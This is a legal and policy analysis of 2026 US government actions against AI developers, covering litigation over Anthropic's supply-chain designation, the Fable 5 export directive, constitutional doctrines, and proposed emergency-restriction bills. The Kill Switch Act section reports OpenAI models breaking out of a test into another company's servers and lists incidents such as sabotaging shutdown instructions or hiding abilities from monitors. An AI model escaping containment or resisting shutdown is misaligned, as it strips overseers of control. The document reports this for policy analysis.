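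The majority read the 2018 law broadly. In their view a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, so the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They answered the point about remote access by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length.

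The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It reasoned that the need to act quickly justified hearing from Anthropic after the exclusion, and that any error in skipping the advance notice was harmless because the company had since replied and lost. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

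Henderson thought Congress had written the law to address deceptive acts by what she called "nefarious actors". At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats open licensing terms like hostile acts.

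The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because only the older law requires an "adversary". The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. Their disagreement about motive is harder to reconcile, because both designations rested on Michael's memorandum. The majority's account is plausible, since the department clearly cared about the contract term, but the memorandum also cites press statements as evidence of risk, which makes it difficult to say that speech played no part.

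Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

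### What the dispute means for releases

Most of this litigation concerns procurement. Neither designation prevented Anthropic from releasing a model to the public or choosing its first users. Courts tend to give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, but Lin held that Hegseth and Trump had gone beyond the role of customer, partly because of the ban on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic.

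The dispute bears on releases in part because the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" covers ordinary training. A developer that builds limits into a new model and refuses to remove them for the military could therefore be excluded. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking a designation. A developer would have to weigh that risk when deciding which safeguards to put in a model it wants to sell to the government.

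The courts' disagreement over notice also matters because it concerns how quickly the government may act against a domestic AI company without hearing from it. The episode also showed developers how costly a dispute with the government can be. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the designations, and it estimated that the full measures would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

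### Presidential power and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court stopped him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that such an order needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution, and that Truman's had no basis in either. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

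Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has been more influential than Black's. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Someone attacking Order 14409 on this basis would argue as follows:

1. A president may impose duties on private companies only with power from Congress or the Constitution.
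2. The order names no statute that lets Trump control the release of AI models.
3. The order makes developers delay their releases anyway.
4. Therefore the order exceeds his power.

The government would dispute the third premise. Truman's order put federal officials in charge of private factories, while Trump's only invites developers to take part in a review. If developers wait because they fear export controls or lost contracts, their complaint is about those threats, and *Youngstown* has little bearing on it.

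Anthropic's California case suggests that this argument is hard to win. The company claimed that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. This was the only claim on which Lin ruled fully for the government. She said Anthropic's brief references to procurement statutes did not show that the president clearly lacked authority over his agencies' purchases. She still blocked the agencies from carrying out the order, but for other reasons.

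Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's directive against Fable 5 imposed a duty, but it cited the Export Control Reform Act. If the Act covers people using a model on Anthropic's servers, Lutnick acted with Congress's authority and *Youngstown* supports the directive. If it doesn't, he exceeded his statutory authority, which the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) is not by itself a constitutional violation. Critics can point out that Congress was still considering a bill to cover remote access when he acted. That is weaker evidence than Truman's opponents had in *Youngstown*, because Congress had not rejected the bill.

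Because the Act bars most ordinary court review, a challenger would have to show that Lutnick plainly exceeded his powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a long shot. The challenger generally has to show that an official violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The exemption for informational materials might count as such a prohibition, if a court thought it covered a chatbot's answers. So the argument that remote use is not an export, which convinced most of the lawyers who wrote about the directive, could be correct and still fail in court.

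### Free speech and licences to publish

American courts are more suspicious of a ban on speech before publication, known as a prior restraint, than of a penalty afterwards. A ban can suppress speech before anyone outside the government has judged it, while a penalty comes after the public has heard the speech and, in a criminal case, after a trial. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down an order that had closed a scandal-mongering newspaper, though it accepted that a government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. The government can therefore overcome the presumption against prior restraint, but it has to prove a grave and fairly direct danger.

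Whether this doctrine protects AI depends on what the government restricts. *Bernstein* and *Junger* help a developer that wants to publish a paper or its training code, but it is unclear whether they also protect model weights.

It is also uncertain whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs, because they look like speech but no person chose the words. In 2025, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's answers were speech. Developers can argue that they train a model to express some views and avoid others, much as an editor does, and that customers have their own right to receive information. The Supreme Court recognised that right in 1965, when it struck down a law that required the Post Office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

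The Fable 5 directive is the natural target for this objection:

1. Supplying a model's answers to customers is protected speech.
2. Lutnick's letter stopped Anthropic from supplying them to foreigners and required a licence before it could resume.
3. The government may license speech only under clear standards, with a prompt decision and a judge available to review it.
4. The letter had no stated standard or end date, and export law allows almost no review.
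5. Therefore the directive was unconstitutional.

The government has two serious replies. First, it can argue that the answers of a service that writes software and operates tools are not speech, since the directive responded to what Fable 5 could do to other people's computers. Second, it can argue that even if the answers are speech, it did not object to the ideas in them. Courts apply a less demanding test to rules that do not depend on a speaker's message. The Supreme Court used that test in January 2025 to uphold a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it, despite the law's effect on the speech of 170 million American users.

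The TikTok case helps Lutnick less than it first seems to. Congress passed that law after years of concern about Chinese access to Americans' data, gave the company 270 days to find a buyer and provided for review in the D.C. Circuit, whereas Lutnick acted in an afternoon. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for rallies in city parks, the Supreme Court required adequate standards and effective court review even for permit rules that apply regardless of content. If a court accepted that any substantial part of Fable 5's output is speech, the directive's lack of standards would be hard to defend.

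The objection is much weaker against Order 14409, which requires no licence. It would be strongest against a government order forbidding a developer to publish its weights along with a paper explaining them. None of the 2026 measures imposed such a ban, and the federal review framework reportedly exempts open-weight models.

### Requests from officials who can punish

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for four publishers who had sued over the actions of a Rhode Island commission, created in the 1950s to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban books, but it sent a distributor notices listing titles it found objectionable. It also thanked him in advance for his cooperation and told him it could recommend prosecutions. After a police officer asked what he had done about the list, the distributor stopped selling the books. The Court observed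 that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats".

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to business relationships. Maria Vullo regulated insurance companies in New York. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing their other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously let the NRA's case go ahead. Courts in these cases consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

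Applied to the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6, the argument is:

1. Officials may not use the threat of punishment to make a company suppress speech.
2. Two weeks before this request, the same government had shut down a rival's model after the rival declined to withdraw it.
3. OpenAI reasonably understood that it might be next.
4. Therefore the limits were unconstitutional, even though OpenAI agreed to them.

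Two of the four considerations favour this argument. Lutnick, who spoke to Sam Altman the day before the request became public, controlled the licences that had taken Fable 5 offline. Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news", which is at least consistent with pressure. The other two considerations depend on unpublished conversations. If an official said something like "we would hate to see another Fable", a court could treat that as a threat. If officials only described a security concern and asked for help, that was persuasion, which the Constitution allows. OpenAI's earlier voluntary previews would support that account.

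This request also differs from *Vullo* in a way that may matter more. Vullo allegedly used her power over insurers because she disliked what the NRA said about guns, whereas the officials who approached OpenAI seem to have been worried about hacking. They were restricting the supply of a product, and a court would first have to decide that supplying it is speech. *Vullo* fits Anthropic's dispute with Hegseth much better, and Lin relied on it there. She rejected the argument that a dispute about business terms cannot involve protected speech.

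On 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the penalty followed within hours. That timing makes the request stronger evidence of coercion, but once the penalty was imposed, Anthropic's main complaint would be about the penalty itself.

### Evidence and a chance to reply

In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon close to restricted Navy airspace. CFIUS, a committee of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases, told Ralls to stop work, and President Barack Obama then ordered it to sell the projects. Neither gave Ralls the evidence. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the Constitution entitled the company to notice, the unclassified evidence behind the decision and a chance to rebut that evidence, but that the government could withhold classified evidence.

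The court applied a similar rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a company the Defense Department had listed as a "Chinese military company". Unless the government shows a particular need for urgency, it must disclose its unclassified material before the label takes effect, and let the company answer at least in writing. Anthropic could use these cases against the Fable 5 directive:

1. The government must share its unclassified evidence and hear a reply before it takes away a protected interest, unless it shows that it cannot wait.
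2. The directive stopped Anthropic from serving customers who had already signed up.
3. Officials described one jailbreak orally, and Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger.
4. Therefore Anthropic did not get the process it was due.

The second premise can be challenged because the Supreme Court has said since 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could answer that the order also applied to foreigners living in the United States and in practice cut off Americans' access to the model. The government's better argument is urgency, because officials believed they had found a flaw in the safeguards of a model that anyone could buy, and a written exchange might have taken a week. In September the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's claim of urgency, which was if anything weaker because his department had been negotiating with Anthropic for months.

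Urgency can justify a short first step, but it is a weak justification for 18 days. Once Anthropic had taken the model offline on the first night, the government could have given it a page of unclassified reasons while the model stayed down. Anthropic did get White House meetings within two days, and a judge might consider those an adequate chance to reply. But meetings are a weak substitute if officials have still not written down the claims the company is supposed to rebut.

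*Ralls* may also help a developer overcome the export law's limits on judicial review. The law in that case barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that it could still hear a claim about fair procedure.

A developer that won in court might receive a memorandum but still have its model kept offline. The court did not give Ralls its wind farms back, and in Hesai's case it sent the designation back for a better procedure but left it in effect.

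The same objection is much weaker against the NSA director's power to designate a covered frontier model. A designation by itself takes nothing from the developer, and the evidence would mostly be scores on a classified test, which the government may withhold under *Ralls*.

### Why few cases reach a judgment

A constitutional challenge requires a company that is willing to sue. Anthropic sued the Defense Department after losing it as a customer, when it had little left to protect in the relationship. Three months later, with both suits under way, it negotiated with the Commerce Department over Fable 5 and had the model back in 18 days. Lin's first order against Hegseth had taken 17 days, so a lawsuit might have been about as fast, but it would have carried more risk and might have damaged the talks. Other companies were also careful. In the D.C. Circuit, employees of OpenAI and Google filed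 a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, but neither company filed one in its own name.

Customers are less dependent on the government's goodwill, but they may lack standing, which requires a plaintiff to show an injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court found that social media users who said officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts lacked standing. They could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 in June would have a better case because Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch. Developers may also have trouble showing standing because Order 14409's threshold is secret. A company that does not know whether its model is covered can point only to a possible future harm, and courts usually require harm that has happened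 or is imminent.

The government can also sometimes end a case by withdrawing the challenged measure, as happened with Legion LegalTech's suit over Fable 5. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and argued that his case was over. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it would never put him back for the same reasons. Commerce has not publicly promised not to regulate hosted models, so Legion might have been able to continue, but it would have had to pay for years of litigation over a product it could already use again.

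Secrecy can stop a case that gets past these obstacles. Under the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the government may withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. If a claim or a defence cannot proceed without that evidence, a court may dismiss the case. The widows in *Reynolds* wanted the report on the bomber crash that killed their husbands. The report became public about half a century later. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board. The privilege played no part in Lin's ruling because the government filed its whole record publicly, but it could matter a great deal in a dispute over the NSA's benchmark.

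Judges also defer to officials' predictions about national security. Both courts in the Anthropic litigation accepted this but applied it very differently. Lin found that the department's own conduct was inconsistent with the danger it described. The D.C. Circuit majority thought that whether to make a clean break or investigate more slowly was Hegseth's decision. A judge who follows the majority will rarely find that an AI measure goes too far, because almost any claim about a frontier model's future behaviour is a prediction.

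### Which challenge fits which measure

The measures that affect developers most openly are the easiest to challenge in court. Lutnick's directive named a company, imposed a duty and shut down a product. Order 14409 does none of these things, so a court has little to strike down, however much the order influences developers in practice.

| Measure | Strongest challenge | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
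| Order 14409 and the voluntary review | None is strong against the text | It creates no duty |
| The Fable 5 directive | Due process, for the lack of written reasons and evidence | The government's claim of urgency, and a modest remedy |
| The request to limit GPT-5.6 | Informal pressure | No public record of a threat, and doubt about whether releasing a model is speech |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | No statute allowed it, as the government conceded | A possible appeal |
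| Exclusion under the 2018 procurement law | Retaliation for speech | The D.C. Circuit found no causal link |

A free-speech ruling against the Fable 5 directive would limit the government more than a due-process ruling, because it could require published standards for every later order. A free-speech ruling is also less likely, since a court would first have to extend the First Amendment to a hosted model.

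The due-process claim depends partly on the rehearing petition. If the full D.C. Circuit takes the case and rejects Hegseth's one-sentence claim of urgency, the next developer to receive a letter like Lutnick's could demand the unclassified evidence before it has to switch off its model. If the September ruling stands, officials can act before hearing from the company and later argue that its reply would have changed nothing.

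## Proposals to put the power into statute

Congress could settle many of these disputes with a law that sets out when officials may restrict a model, for how long, and how a company can appeal. By early December 2026 it had not passed one. The most detailed attempts are two bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act.

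### The FRONTIER Act's duties and disclosures

The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), describes requirements that depend on a developer's size. The requirements in the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) start with anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. President Biden's reporting rule used the same figure, but the bill also counts operations used in later fine-tuning. Every such developer would have to publish a report on each new model, including the results of its tests for catastrophic risk, by the day the model launches.

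A "large" developer has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay an outside auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. A "very large" developer has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It would also need a government-licensed assessor, independent of the AI industry, to judge at least every six months whether its safeguards are good enough. The assessor is meant to catch weak frameworks, since a company that faithfully follows one could still pass its audit.

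Registration under the bill requires names, owners, contact details and a fee. It is not a licence to release a model, because the bill gives no official the power to refuse it.

Companies could redact trade secrets, security details and anything that would endanger the public, but they would have to explain each redaction and give the government a full copy. Commerce would receive confidential reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, and confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from models that large developers use internally. Assessors' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, but the company would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days, and federal or state lawyers could challenge redactions that seemed too broad. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an earlier OpenAI proposal, Khan (2026) had warned that a developer could hide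 almost anything behind "appropriate redactions" unless somebody could rule on them, as the bill allows for assessors' reports.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes the post's power to make rules as "narrow". The bar on lowering thresholds protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand, but if better methods let someone train a dangerous model with half as much computation, officials would have to go back to Congress to cover it.

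### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, sale or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". In outline, this is a present or impending danger that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon (including a cyber weapon), committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

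The procedure has four steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too imminent for that, he must explain why in writing. The order lapses after 45 days at most, and he cannot repeat it on the same facts.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, show the company all the information he relied on, and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
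3. He may then issue a final order, with written reasons. It lapses after 90 days unless he renews it on a new finding.
4. The company can ask the federal district court in Washington to set aside a final order as arbitrary or unlawful. Before then, a court can hear only constitutional claims.

The Secretary would have to publish final orders, explain any redactions, and send every order to four congressional committees within three days. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed an order could face ten years in prison.

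The hearing is weaker than it looks because the official who runs it works for the Secretary who issued the order. The right to see the evidence is surprisingly strong because the bill makes no exception for classified material, which the court in *Ralls*, the wind-farm case, let the government withhold. Intelligence agencies would surely ask for an exception before the bill became law.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and the CAISI bill

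Lieu and Moran's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, and the department could order them to use it after a "covered incident". Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the bill came days after OpenAI disclosed the incident in which its models broke out of a test.

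The bill applies only after an incident has happened. The incident could be a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, pursuing a goal nobody intended, or unintentionally killing at least ten people or causing $100 million in damage. Incidents during "structured testing" do not count. OpenAI could therefore have argued that its July break-in fell outside the bill, and the government could have replied that the test stopped being structured once the models were in another company's servers. The bill would be clearer if its sponsors settled this point.

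| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers an order can reach | Any that has trained or begun training a model above 10^26 operations | Those that sell hosted access to a system needing over $100 million of computing power, and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
| Who may restrict a model | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA |
| Grounds | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has occurred |
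| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None |
| What others learn | Final orders and redacted safety reports, published | A report to Congress; notice to affected users where practicable |
| What stays confidential | Trade secrets, security details, incident reports | Nonpublic information that companies submit |
| Appeal | Hearing, then district court after a final order | Petition within 48 hours, or the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |
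| Status | H.R. 9925, stalled in committee | H.R. 9917, no floor vote |

The Kill Switch Act's appeal process is fast but limited. A petition is automatically denied if the department does not answer within five days. The company can go to court immediately, which the FRONTIER Act does not allow, and it may need to because the Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order.

Obernolte has a separate bill that would write CAISI, the federal testing centre, into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the centre again and authorise $20 million a year through 2032, twice its 2026 budget. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. As Roll Call describes it,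 the bill covers the centre's existence, money and staff, and has no provisions for restricting a model or appealing against a restriction. If it became law, a president could no longer abolish the centre by memo, but could still tell it to stop publishing unless Congress forbade that.

Both of Obernolte's bills overlap with the Great American AI Act, a broader draft that he and Trahan released in June. The draft's most disputed feature is its three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would also block state rules on AI developers' transparency, audits and incident reports, but without the three-year limit.

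### Fable 5 under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be the "exclusive means" for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Act had been in force on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export law to close Fable 5, Anthropic could have sued over any such order issued outside Section 8, and the order would have been unenforceable.

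Lutnick might have tried to avoid section 8 by arguing that his letter was an ordinary export matter, since it relied partly on the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the model. The bill partly guards against this by covering any action based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. A judge would have had to compare the letter with what officials told Anthropic that day.

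To use section 8, Lutnick would have needed evidence of an impending disaster. Amazon's researchers had found several software flaws and one working exploit, far short of $1 billion in damage. He could have pointed to the stronger abilities that Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5 and argued that the next jailbreak would release them. Anthropic would have answered that other models could find the same flaws, but the bill is unclear about whether that answer would suffice. It counts help with a cyber weapon only if the help "is not publicly available", which favours Anthropic. But its separate exception for public information covers only information available from a source "other than a foundation model", so matching results from GPT-5.5 would not qualify.

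Under this proposal, Lutnick could still have closed the model on the evening of 12 June, as long as he stated the basis for the order, described the danger and set out what Anthropic had to do to end it. The four committees would have had copies by 15 June, three days before House members wrote to ask for his reasons. If Anthropic had applied that day to have the order lifted, Lutnick would have had to answer in writing by 29 June. Without a final order, the restriction would have ended by 27 July.

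Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, so Anthropic might not have got Fable 5 back any sooner under the bill. No court could have reviewed the provisional order in those 18 days, except on constitutional grounds. The bill also sets no minimum notice period, so an official could claim that the 90-minute warning Anthropic's source described was enough. But Anthropic would have known the accusation and the end date, and might have faced a narrower order. Section 8 lets the Secretary restrict particular uses, or allow a model to run with specified safeguards. He could have suspended Fable 5's security work and left the rest on sale. Export law made that very difficult because it focuses on nationality.

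The exclusivity clause might also cover informal pressure, because it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. A request like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6 could qualify if officials made it because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To enforce the clause, OpenAI would still have had to sue the government while trying to please it.

### Testers who can say no

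OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for a federal law in June, but disagreed about what should happen when a model fails a test. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to test every frontier model before release but could not block one, and a developer could launch if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed, much as the Federal Aviation Administration controls aircraft. Khan points out that OpenAI's requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up, which makes the argument over $20 million or $100 million more important.

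Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed outside testing, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Blocking training is harder for officials than blocking a release, because they have to judge a model that does not exist yet, but it addresses the risk that a model is stolen or escapes before anyone sells it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders also apply to development, though only once the danger is imminent.

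David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Regulatory capture is an industry's control of the rules meant to restrain it, often because large companies can afford requirements that would ruin small ones. The charge has some force. Khan, who does not side with Sacks in this argument, says that audits and tests can act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up entering the frontier market, and that the most technically capable company can influence a regulator that keeps revising its standards. But capture depends on who has to pay and who writes the tests, and a rule that starts at $10 billion of spending does not burden a start-up. The unpublished framework that the White House prefers is also open to the charge, because the largest developers commented on a draft.

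The Center for American Progress bases its proposal on distrust of the president rather than of the companies. It imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. The centre would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. These conditions would apply whatever legal authority officials used and even if the model's weights were open. The FRONTIER Act provides much of the disclosure and court review. Neither bill would prevent the abuse the centre describes, because neither sets rules for choosing trusted partners.

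A congressional override is harder to design. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote alone. It has to pass a bill ending the order and send it to the president, who would presumably veto it. A restriction that expired unless Congress voted to extend it would avoid this problem, but a justified restriction could lapse during a recess.

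Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia have already made promises in the accord they signed at the White House on 29 September. Unlike the federal review framework, the accord is public. Mascellino lists four layers: controls on a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act's duties for large developers, and the two-page text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. But the accord gives officials no power over a release and companies no protection from officials, and the main consequence of skipping an audit would be embarrassment. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

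### What the European Union keeps confidential

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has public rules but keeps much of what companies submit private. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American bill's figure. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, and may argue that its model does not pose the risk. The Commission publishes a list of the models it has designated as posing systemic risk. Because the threshold is public, a developer can estimate before training whether the rules will apply, which it cannot do with the NSA's classified threshold.

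Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, but the Act only requires them to publish a summary of the training data. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

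Article 78 sets confidentiality rules for the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections and audits, public and national security, legal proceedings, and classified information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it from hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can share confidential material with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality arrangement. Authorities can still exchange information among themselves and issue warnings.

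The EU AI Act requires officials to protect the information they receive, but it does not give them a general licence to hide how they use their powers. American developers have accepted this arrangement in practice. OpenAI wrote in its June blueprint that US companies had signed the code of practice that accompanies the Act, and Khan suggests that Congress could borrow the code's format for disclosures. The EU law is weaker on public disclosure of danger. A developer can meet its publication duty without telling anyone outside government how well its model can hack, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a public report at launch.

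### Executive action or a statute

The best argument for executive action is that it was available when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and Congress had no law ready. Trump signed an order eight weeks later. Officials can also revise a classified test as models improve, while a threshold in a statute stays fixed until Congress changes it. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, said that the Senate "moves like a glacier" compared with the risks. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

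Congress may be slow to pass laws, but a law can still let officials act quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could close a model in an afternoon, as Lutnick did. A statute would also outlast a change of president, which Biden's order did not. It would help the government in a real emergency too, because most of the lawyers who commented on the Fable 5 directive doubted that it was legal, and officials facing a far more dangerous model would not want to depend on a similar directive.

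A more serious objection is that a statute would replace a doubtful power with a clear one. Someone who fears political abuse might prefer a Commerce Secretary who has to stretch export law and risk losing in court to one who holds an undisputed power backed by prison sentences. But legal doubt protected Anthropic very little in June. The company obeyed within hours, negotiated, and never got a ruling. A clear power with a 45-day limit and a duty to give reasons would restrain officials more than a doubtful power that is too risky to challenge. It would restrain them further if a court could review a provisional order within, say, two weeks.

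Neither House bill is likely to pass in its present form. The bill in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced. In September the chair of one of them, Energy and Commerce, said the bill would not advance, according to Faisal's *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (2026), which draws on *New York Times* reporting. Several committees claim authority over AI and compete to lead. Obernolte and Trahan have since released a revised outline, under which the Senate would confirm the head of a new Office of AI Security and companies with more than $5 billion in annual revenue would be subject to outside evaluations. Three other House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November.

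Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats are due to take control of both chambers, and Faisal expects the new committee leaders to favour stronger oversight. A law limiting President Trump's power over AI models would still need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.
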